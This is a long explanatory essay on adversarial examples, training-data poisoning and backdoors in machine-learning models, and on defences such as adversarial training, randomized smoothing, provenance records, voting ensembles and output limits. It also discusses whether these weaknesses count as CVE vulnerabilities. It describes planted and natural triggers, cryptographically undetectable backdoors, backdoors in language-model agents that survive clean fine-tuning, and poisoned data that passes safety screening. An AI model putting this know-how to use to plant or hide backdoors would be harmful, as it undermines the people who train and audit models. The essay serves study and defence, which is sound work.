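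If a pattern predicts the label but looks like noise, it could be an artefact of the dataset, such as a trace left by the camera used for most of the ship pictures. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond instead to small parts that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

They tested this by training a classifier on altered images with permuted labels, so that only non-robust features could help it, and then testing it on images built to contain only the features of a robust classifier. If the non-robust features were unrelated to the robust ones, the classifier should have scored no better than chance. On a set of nine animal classes, where chance is 11.1%, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, it scored only between 11.1% and 14.3%, so the evidence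 there is much weaker.

Another of Ilyas and colleagues' results has held up less well. They built a training set meant to contain only robust features and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the classifier kept 42.2% accuracy against changes of up to 3/255 but only 2.0% against changes of up to 8/255. A classifier trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, kept 61.6% at the larger limit. The classifier trained on the "robust" set still seemed to have learned non-robust features, perhaps because robust features are partly made of them.

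*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the fragile patterns are useful for anything besides predicting labels. It compares ordinary training on labelled images with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of a picture similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. Li and colleagues ran all four methods on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the same method's accuracy on normal images.

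On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 with every method, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier looked only at training with labels, where the two kinds scored almost the same, 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compared these features to a backdoor trigger, which can also predict a label without containing any information about what the picture shows.

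This doesn't refute the relabelling experiment, since the patterns still predict the labels of normal images, but it weakens the suggestion that they are as informative as the shape of an ear. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the architecture is the same. Crawford and colleagues' four extra models all shared the attacked model's training method, so a pattern that counts as a feature of the data by their measure may be one that only this kind of training picks up.

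### Features that share space

Some researchers have recently looked for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) start from the hypothesis of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs, but it causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

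Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "stop sign" by 0.1, and the network filters out any stop-sign signal below 0.5. In a normal photograph, perhaps three of the 100 are present at full strength. They add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the signal, which is too little to have an effect. An attacker can activate all 100 at a tenth of full strength, which adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 and makes the network detect a stop sign. The change looks like noise to a person because most of the features have nothing to do with stop signs.

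Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable, apart from a dip when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. Ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones.

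The evidence from larger networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set or measure the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, a common image classifier, using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were better for more robust versions of the classifier. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but had not ruled one out. They concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one.

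If they are right, bugs and features are harder to tell apart. On their account, an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a frog activates a mixture of individually useful features, and a new network trained on such images learns those features. That would explain the relabelling result. The individual features are real regularities in the data, but they affect the frog score only because the network packs them together. Another paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), leaves open whether networks only limit this interference or also use it.

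### Telling a planted trigger from a natural feature

An attacker who plants a backdoor knows where the pattern came from, but a defender who has only the training set does not. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A classifier trained on the result tended to label other pictures as cats when a hat was added to them. But cats in hats are plausible photographs with correct labels, and an unpoisoned dataset could contain them by chance. In another case, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a small tennis ball to an unrelated photograph was enough to make the classifier label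 it "tennis ball", because of the way ImageNet's tennis-ball pictures look. They also cite a finding that deer antlers work in the same way on CIFAR-10.

Searching the data for backdoors therefore requires an assumption about what they look like. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the network's internal representation. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can often design a trigger that violates it. The hat, for example, gets past a defence designed to find a small patch.

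Khaddaj and colleagues chose the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ other training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

One more training picture of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, whereas one more picture with grass in it changes very little. In this sense, the breed is a stronger feature than the grass. The trigger in a successful backdoor must also be strong at some point as poisoned examples are added, because the model does not respond to the trigger when no training example contains it and responds reliably when enough of them do. If a natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and the researchers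 see no reason for a defence to single out the planted one in that case.

To estimate these strengths without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and used the results to calculate roughly how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly support one another. In most tests, they removed the 10% of examples that appeared in such groups most often.

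In tests of eight attacks, undefended models correctly classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of images with the trigger. After the removal and retraining, they correctly classified between 83.1% and 85.1%, but their accuracy on clean images fell by roughly two or three percentage points. An earlier defence did about as well on most of the attacks but reached only 71.3% on one.

The assumption at first failed in one of the eight cases. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, so even a random half contained more than enough poison. One more poisoned example made no difference, and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% instead solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues could check their measurements against a list of the poisoned examples, which a real defender would not have. And if nobody has poisoned the data, the strongest feature is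 a natural one, so a defender who removes a fixed share of examples removes clean data.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The tennis ball was one of many such cases. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 models trained normally on clean data. They searched for triggers that make a model misclassify most inputs without changing what a person sees in them. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

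A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, caused one image classifier to assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. The patch planted in an earlier attack was larger, covering 4.6% of the picture. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the result to negative for 90% of test reviews. The word may have reached the training data through the review site Rotten Tomatoes, but this is an untested guess.

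These triggers work on many inputs, like a planted trigger and unlike adversarial examples computed for a single image. Tao and colleagues therefore define a backdoor vulnerability to include both planted and unplanted triggers, and compare it to a software flaw, which is usually accidental but occasionally deliberate. They say the main cause is the dataset's composition, though the architecture and training procedure also have some influence. However, they found the triggers through optimisation, which can find blind spots as well as real patterns, so a working trigger doesn't by itself show which of the two it exploits.

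Finding an exploitable pattern in a model doesn't show that anyone poisoned it. An investigator still needs other evidence, such as suspicious files in the training set or a record of who supplied them.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a more powerful attacker, who trains the model for somebody else. In its example, a bank hires a company to build a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it. The paper proves that this backdoor can be undetectable to the bank, in two different senses.

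One proof covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the answers. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier checks whether part of each application, such as the last digits of the amounts, is a valid signature, and changes its answer if it is. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which this classifier and one without the check give different answers. This works with any model if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that they exist, but nobody has proved it. A bank that could read the program might still notice the signature check.

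The other proof covers a bank that has everything, including the parameters and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks. These have one hidden layer, whose weights the company is supposed to draw at random and never train. The company instead uses weights that look random but contain a hidden direction, and it can otherwise follow the agreed training procedure exactly. In networks whose hidden units compute cosines, adding the key to an application flips the sign of every unit's output, which reverses the decision. The proof for these networks assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard. In networks of ReLUs, which are units that output zero for any negative input, the key makes the units' inputs vary more, which lets the company raise the network's output. The proof for these networks assumes that it is hard to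 detect a faint planted signal in random data.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this second result a proof of concept. It doesn't cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, or an outsider who only poisons data. They suspect that poisoning would usually leave detectable traces. A practical weakness is that anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, which isn't a problem with the signature version.

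Khaddaj and colleagues hold that the search for a backdoor is ill-defined until someone specifies what distinguishes a trigger from any other feature. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes backdoors for which this distinction is clear, because someone holds a key, but no efficient test can draw it. Anyone might discover and exploit the adversarial examples that arise in ordinary training, whereas these backdoors are planted deliberately and only the key holder can exploit them. They need not correspond to any pattern in the data. Yet a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example could be indistinguishable from one that has none.

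### Predictive patterns and intended functions

In everyday talk about software, "it's not a bug, it's a feature" means that somebody wanted the program to behave that way. The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper plays on this phrase, but they define a feature only by a function's correlation with a label. A pattern can therefore be a feature even if no developer wanted the model to use it or knew it was there.

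Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to an image ought not to matter, while training only optimises for accuracy. They conclude that developers who want a model to ignore fragile patterns must build that preference into training. The people who collected pictures of tennis balls presumably wanted a model that recognises tennis balls, and had no view on what it should do with a photograph of a dog that has one in the corner. The model's reliance on the ball resulted from the pictures and the loss function they chose.

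Whether a pattern is predictive also depends on the data. In the poisoned spam filter's training set, the trigger "quorvex" predicted the label "legitimate", so it was a useful feature there. Once the attacker starts using it, only spam contains it, so the filter's rule is wrong every time. The attacker, not the provider, intended the filter to rely on "quorvex".

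## What can be repaired, and at what cost

If the e-mail provider found out about "quorvex", it could add a rule that junks any message containing the word. In a filter that adds up word weights, it could instead set the word's weight to zero. In a neural network, many parameters usually produce the effect together, so there is no single weight to reset. Neither the rule nor the reset would help against a second trigger that the provider doesn't know about.

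### Patching a line and retraining a model

The memory error has a much cleaner fix. Developers add a length check to the code that copies attachment names, send a message with an overlong attachment name to confirm that the program now rejects it, and rerun their existing tests on ordinary mail. The check doesn't affect names of normal length. Every customer receives the same new version and can compare its hash with the published one.

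Correcting a learned spam filter's mistake on one message also changes how it scores other mail. Suppose a spammer got a message through by adding 200 harmless words, each with a weight of −0.01. The provider then trains the filter on that message, labelled as spam, until its score rises by 2 points. Each word in the message gains about 0.01, which brings the weights of the harmless words close to zero. A genuine e-mail with 50 of those words now scores 0.5 points higher and may land in the junk folder, although the filter used to handle it correctly.

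Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, told security teams to expect slower and less complete fixes for learned systems than for ordinary software. They describe the winner of a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise. It was trained on over a billion additional images and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, but the same kind of attack still worked more than half the time. Ordinary patches can also take a long time to arrive and make computers slower, as the fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, did.

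A vendor also can't send everyone the same fix if each customer's model has adapted to its user, as a phone's face recognition may do. An input that causes an error in one customer's model might have no effect on another's, and no published hash can show which copies are safe.

### Adversarial training

The best-tested defence against evasion is to attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

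$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(y, f_\phi(x')\big)\Big]$$

The developer looks for parameters that minimize the loss after the attacker has made the change, within the distance limit $\varepsilon$, that maximizes it. In practice, the computer takes a batch of training images, runs projected gradient descent on each one for about ten steps, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images with their original labels. It then runs a new attack on the updated model, because the update has changed which alterations raise the loss most.

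For the stop-sign classifier, the worst attack can be calculated exactly. Changing each pixel by 0.02 can lower the score by at most 2, so a photograph is safe only if it scores above 2. Training against this attack penalises thousands of tiny weights that an attacker can exploit together, and favours patterns such as the sign's outline, which the same changes barely affect.

If the loss were low for every permitted change, no attack within the limit could succeed. But in a deep network the search for the worst change is only approximate, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the model is safe.

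RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended models on CIFAR-10. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which may change each pixel by up to 8/255. In April 2026 the top model came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
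|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, adversarial training | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| A mixture of an ordinary and a robust classifier | 95.19% | 69.71% |

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) separates the errors a model makes without an attack from those an attack causes. The top model misclassifies 6.32% of images without an attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 19.97%. The total, 26.29%, is an average over all images, but an attacker who can choose the image needs only one that works.

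These scores are also upper limits, since a better attack can only lower them. One model on the leaderboard scored 75.28% against AutoAttack but 73.10% against an attack adapted to a component its developers had added. Many earlier defences did far worse. Vassilev and colleagues cite one paper in which attacks defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another in which they defeated 13 defences.

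That history is a reason for caution about *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which reports 76.63% accuracy under attack for a randomized defence that doesn't use adversarial training. The distance limit was the same, but the test used a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

The top model was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's own training set. The ten-step attack alone makes each training step require about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance under attack with current methods would take 25,000 modern chips about 3,000 years. They also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used.

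People seem to reach the same ceiling. In a small test with human viewers, the researchers estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. For example, one altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. Even a distance limit of 8/255 therefore permits some changes that alter the right answer, so no model should be expected to score 100% on this test.

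### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that making a model robust can unavoidably reduce its accuracy. They constructed two-class data in which one sturdy feature matches the label 95% of the time. Thousands of other features are each mostly noise with a slight lean towards the right label, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by twice that lean reverses the average and barely affects the sturdy feature.

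After the attack, an example whose sturdy feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose sturdy feature is wrong. Ordinary examples with a wrong sturdy feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on 1% of the data, so it must get at least four fifths of these examples right. It therefore gets at least four fifths of the attacked examples that look the same wrong, and its accuracy under attack is at most one fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the sturdy feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary error rate is $\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

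Real photographs of different classes may be far enough apart for a classifier to resist evasion without losing accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel, while the usual attacker can change a pixel by only 0.031. An attacked image therefore stays at least 0.18 away from every image of another class, and a classifier that chose the nearest class would label it correctly. Three other image collections gave similar results after the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

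This proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but only if one knows every image that could occur in each class. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every dog photograph in the training set. Yang and colleagues blamed existing training methods for the trade-off, because the robust models they tested did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap for two of the methods.

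The two results don't contradict each other, because the classes overlap in the constructed data and are well separated in the collected photographs. But that separation is only between existing photographs, so it doesn't show that every altered image within 0.031 of one keeps its label. The horse that people no longer recognised suggests that some don't.

Current robust models are usually less accurate on normal images than ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where accuracy figures existed for an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. These figures are for models meant to resist attackers who can change every pixel slightly. Only two robust models did better than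 their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. The mixed classifier's 95.19% stands out on the leaderboard but is below the 99.5% that the best ordinary models reach.

An e-mail provider whose filter lost 8 points would make 80,000 more mistakes on every million messages, including on days when nobody attacked it.

### Guarantees from added noise

Adversarial training makes attacks harder to find, whereas randomized smoothing can prove that none exists within a stated distance. The defender adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing that answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common class comes up with probability at least $p_A$,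 and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, the safe distance is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With two classes, the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the noise $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the top-class probability $p_A$ is 0.9, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the radius $R$ is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

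The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and 90% of the cloud is on the right side of the classifier's boundary. An attacker who changes the input moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's path, 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the cloud's centre. Any shorter move leaves more than half the cloud on the right side, so the most common answer stays the same. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

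More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, one classifier was right on 67% of normal images, and both right and provably safe within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. Another, which used four times as much noise, was right on only 44%, and both right and provably safe within a radius of 3 on 12%.

The defender also has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so a certificate has a small chance of being false. Lowering that chance, or certifying a larger radius, takes more samples. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture, and certifying 50,000 pictures would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per picture.

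Another approach avoids sampling by limiting how fast a model's score can change. In the stop-sign classifier, the squares of the 10,000 weights add up to 1, so moving a photograph by a straight-line distance of $t$ changes its score by at most $t$. A photograph that scores +1 is therefore certain to keep its classification if it moves by less than 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with this kind of limit in every layer and scaled them to between one and two billion parameters. Earlier networks of this type mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer.

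Both methods measure straight-line distance, so they leave out many attacks. The attack that moved all 10,000 pixels by 0.02 covers a distance of 2, far outside either radius. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of 0.64 to one pixel, or of only 0.0064 to all of them, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Distance limits of any kind are also a poor measure of attacks such as stickers on a road or words added to spam.

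The same mismatch appears in network security. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calculates that a certified radius of 0.05 covers changes of only about 0.010 to 0.013 per feature when every feature changes at once, while the attacker in its threat model can change each feature by 0.05. The guarantee also depends on the attacker changing only certain features. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong, as when a classifier labels a malicious connection harmless throughout the certified radius.

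### Keeping poison out of the training data

Developers can start defending against poisoning by recording where their data came from. The provider can log the source of each training message, restrict who may add or relabel examples, and store a hash of every file. If the provider later finds that an account belongs to a spammer, it can use the log to delete everything the account contributed. But a record of the source can be accurate even when the content is malicious, as with web comments written to poison a model.

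Filters check the content of training examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe a filter for spam, proposed by Nelson and colleagues, that trains a model with and without each new message and rejects the message if accuracy falls. This can catch spam full of business words, but not messages containing "quorvex", which leave accuracy on ordinary mail unchanged. It also needs an extra training run for every example. Filters that look for outliers inside the trained network work best when the poison is a fairly large share of the data, and two well-known ones failed against correctly labelled backdoor examples in malware detection.

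Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to plant many more poisoned documents. Suppose a filter catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly rejects 1% of clean ones. Of 250 poisoned documents, only about 12 would get through, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. The attacker would have to plant 5,000 to get 250 past the filter. But a developer with 100 million clean documents would lose a million of them, which may include the unusual ones the model most needs. An attacker may also learn to write documents that the filter misses. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

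### Removing what a model has learned

Once the provider knows which examples are poisoned, it can delete them and retrain from scratch. For the threshold filter, deleting the 25 planted messages brings the threshold back to exactly 5. The provider may first have to work backwards from a misjudged message to the examples responsible, which Vassilev and colleagues call poison forensics. Retraining can also be too expensive. Lohn and Hoffman recount that OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 and decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

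Developers who can't retrain sometimes try to repair the finished model. One approach is to search for a pattern that reliably pushes inputs into the wrong class, which they assume is the trigger. They can then fine-tune the model on correctly labelled examples containing the pattern, or prune the parts of the network that respond to it. For the spam filter, fine-tuning would mean training on spam that contains "quorvex", labelled as spam, until the word's weight rises again. These methods generally assume a fixed pattern, so they can miss a trigger that changes with the input.

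Fine-tuning on clean data is simpler because it doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it may not remove the trigger's effect. Clean mail never contains "quorvex", so training on it doesn't change the word's weight. In a neural network, however, the trigger shares parameters with other behaviour, so clean training can weaken its effect by accident.

This fits the mixed results of the poisoning experiments on language models. Training on clean data switched off the backdoor planted in refusal examples, but the backdoor in the largest agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived it. Clarke and colleagues found clean data that strengthened a backdoor. A developer who fine-tunes a suspect model therefore has little evidence that the backdoor is gone unless they also test the model with the trigger.

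### Voting among 99 models

Voting among models can give a guarantee against poisoning without anyone having to find the poisoned examples. The developer divides the training data into 99 parts using a fixed rule, such as a hash of each example's content, and trains a separate model on each part. The 99 models then vote on every new input. An inserted example lands in one part, so it can affect only one model.

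Suppose 70 models vote "spam" and 29 vote "not spam". An attacker who inserted 20 examples could change at most 20 votes, and even if all 20 moved from "spam" to "not spam", "spam" would still win by 50 to 49. With 21 inserted examples, "not spam" might win by 50 to 49. Altering an existing example can change two votes, because the altered version may move to another part and so affect a second model. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the inserted examples contain, and it also covers messages with a hidden trigger if the vote on them is lopsided enough.

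The drawback of splitting the training data among 99 voting models is that each model learns from only about 1% of it. If the training set contains only 50 examples of some unusual kind of message, about 60 of the models will be trained without any of them. Khaddaj and colleagues criticize a well-known voting method for this reason, noting that many features important for accuracy occur in only a few examples. As a result, the method can certify resistance to only a limited number of poisoned examples while staying competitive in accuracy.

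Guaranteeing a result against 250 inserted documents would require a lead of more than 500 votes, so it would take more than 500 models even if they all agreed. Each model would have to process every input. That may be affordable for a small spam filter, but it would be very expensive for a large language model, and it isn't obvious how hundreds of models should vote on a paragraph of text.

### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

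Operators can also accept some model errors and limit their consequences. The CERT Coordination Center recommends this alongside adversarial training, because a machine-learning tool, like any other software, needs defences around it.

The simplest limit is on what a model's output can trigger. A filter that moves suspected spam to a junk folder, instead of deleting it, lets users recover genuine mail that a poisoned model has misclassified. An assistant that only summarises e-mail doesn't need permission to send any. If it needs to send mail, ordinary code can restrict it to addresses in the user's contacts. An injected instruction to forward messages to a stranger then fails even if the model follows it, and developers can test this rule as thoroughly as the length check on attachment names. However, the rule also stops the assistant from writing to new clients, and it doesn't prevent a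 false summary or a message to the wrong contact.

Adding a check helps when it fails in different circumstances from the others. If two filters each miss 10% of crafted messages and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If the same wording fools both, 10% still get through. Because attacks often transfer between models trained for the same task, a second text classifier may add little. Checking when the linked domain was registered would be harder to fool with wording. Lohn and Hoffman similarly recommend independent or redundant sensors. A car that compared its camera's view with a map might detect that three stickers had led it towards the wrong side of the road.

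Human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, but somebody has to decide which cases a person sees. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sent analysts the pages it marked as uncertain, so an attacker who makes the model confidently wrong avoids that review. A rule that requires approval for certain actions, such as payments or permanent deletions, applies however confident the model is, but the reviews take time. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 requests a day fill more than eight hours, and someone who approves almost all of them may stop reading carefully.

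### Remediation, mitigation and bounded guarantees

Whether a measure counts as remediation depends on the system and the security policy. If the policy is that an assistant must never send mail to strangers, restricting it to known contacts removes that vulnerability from the assistant, although the model inside it is still as easy to manipulate. Most measures available for the model itself are mitigations. Ordinary software usually relies on mitigations temporarily, but learned models often rely on them permanently. Some people conclude that a weakness nobody can fix is not a vulnerability, but that is a separate dispute.

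| Measure | Kind | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Length check for the memory error | Remediation | Covers that error only |
| Deleting poisoned examples and retraining from the beginning | Remediation of that poisoning | Someone must identify the poison |
| Taking away a permission, or restricting it in code | Remediation for the policy that the code enforces | The model can still be wrong |
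| Adversarial training | Mitigation | Attacks within the limit still succeed on some inputs |
| Provenance records and data filters | Mitigation | Honest-looking poison gets through |
| Fine-tuning or pruning to remove a backdoor | Mitigation | Hard to confirm without the trigger |
| Caps and delays on live learning | Mitigation | Patient attackers with many accounts remain |
| Independent checks and human approval | Mitigation | Shared blind spots and tired reviewers |
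| Randomized smoothing | Guarantee with high probability | Only for changes shorter than the certified radius |
| Limits on how fast the score can change | Guarantee | Only for changes shorter than the certified radius |
| Voting among separately trained models | Guarantee | Only while inserted examples number less than half the winning margin |

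## The arguments for calling these effects vulnerabilities or normal operation

Calling a particular spam filter vulnerable can seem pointless if nobody knows how to build one that catches every crafted message. People who disagree about this are often answering different questions. Some ask whether a vulnerability exists at all, while others ask whether it lies in the model, the application that uses it, or the supply chain that delivered the data and parameters.

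Someone can accept that the e-mail provider has a vulnerability and still deny that its filtering model has one. If the provider trained the model itself, where the vulnerability is hardly matters, because the same company has to deal with it either way. It matters a lot if the provider bought the model, because the seller should warn every other customer about a vulnerability in the model, but not about one in the provider's own mail server.

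### NVIDIA's case for normal operation

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which appeared in September 2025, sets out the normal-operation view in detail. The chip maker gives four reasons for not assigning CVE identifiers to models:

- When a crafted input fools a model, the model "applies its parameters as trained", so it has not malfunctioned.
- Any model that people can query freely is open to the same attacks, so an identifier for one model only repeats what is true of all of them.
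- CVE identifiers exist to track separate weaknesses that somebody can fix, and susceptibility to these attacks isn't one.
- The application is at fault, because it should have controlled access to the model, watched for hostile queries and filtered the output.

NVIDIA compares the model to a database under blind SQL injection. In this attack, someone types text into a web application's search box, and the application inserts it into a database query. The attacker uses the text to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the first letter of a stored password comes before "n", and learns the answer from a slight difference in the page. About five questions are enough to find each letter. The database answers every query as its designers intended, and the vulnerability lies in the application that passed a stranger's text to it.

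NVIDIA allows one exception, for cases where an attacker poisons the training data and plants a backdoor. The resulting parameters are "a discrete, trackable artifact", and an identifier might help people avoid them. Even then, NVIDIA thinks supply chain checks are often the better remedy.

### Correct execution

Correct execution doesn't rule out a vulnerability, since the mail server's processor also executes the memory error exactly as written. A defender of NVIDIA's position could answer that only the memory error breaks a rule of the programming language. This difference shows that the model has no coding error, but CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability covers more than coding errors.

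NVIDIA itself proposes a better test: whether the model has failed its "intended inference function" in a way that violates a security property. The answer depends on how one describes that function. NVIDIA finds almost no failures because it describes the function as mapping inputs to outputs, but people install spam filters to sort mail. A filter that lets the wrong mail through fails at that job, even if the attacker exploited a pattern that really predicts the label.

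The comparison with a database also fits a spam filter poorly. A database is supposed to run an authorised application's queries without judging whether they are honest, whereas a spam filter's only job is to judge messages from people who may be dishonest. The comparison fits a general-purpose language model in a customer-service application better, because the application's developers decide what the model may see and do.

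### The MD5 precedent

The CVE catalogue already contains a weakness that every correct implementation of an algorithm shares. MD5 turns any file into a 128-bit hash. There are more possible files than hashes, so some pairs of files must have the same hash. MD5 was secure only as long as nobody could find such a pair, called a collision.

Researchers learned to find hash collisions and used them to attack web certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. A certificate authority signs only a certificate's hash. An attacker who has two certificates with the same hash can therefore ask the authority to sign the harmless one, then attach that signature to the other.

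The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2004-2761 Detail* states that MD5 "is not collision resistant" and that this makes spoofing easier. Even a correct implementation of MD5 has this weakness, so a weakness can receive a CVE identifier even when the algorithm works as specified and every user of it is affected. Collisions also resemble a classifier's mistakes in that some are bound to exist, and security depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find a useful one.

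One reply is that people could stop relying on MD5, but nobody can offer a comparable replacement for the usual way of training neural networks. Ubuntu's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009) lists repaired versions of the browser Firefox and of NSS, a cryptographic library, so administrators who looked up the identifier knew what to install.

Spring and colleagues considered this difference when they asked whether gradient descent should have a CVE identifier. They compared it with floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of handling fractions on a computer, whose rounding errors sometimes cause vulnerabilities. Programmers know how to use floating-point numbers safely, so each program that mishandles them gets its own identifier. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that under the CVE rules of the time, a single identifier would have to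 cover every system that used it. The current rules still provide for a single identifier when nobody can use a product's functionality securely.

MD5 is also a weaker precedent because people who used it for signatures relied on a definite property, that nobody could produce a collision. Anyone could confirm that this property had failed by hashing two colliding files. Sellers of spam filters rarely promise that nobody can reword a scam to get it past the filter.

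### Weaknesses without a fix

Under CERT/CC's definition, a condition that lets someone violate a security policy is a vulnerability whether or not anyone knows how to remove it.

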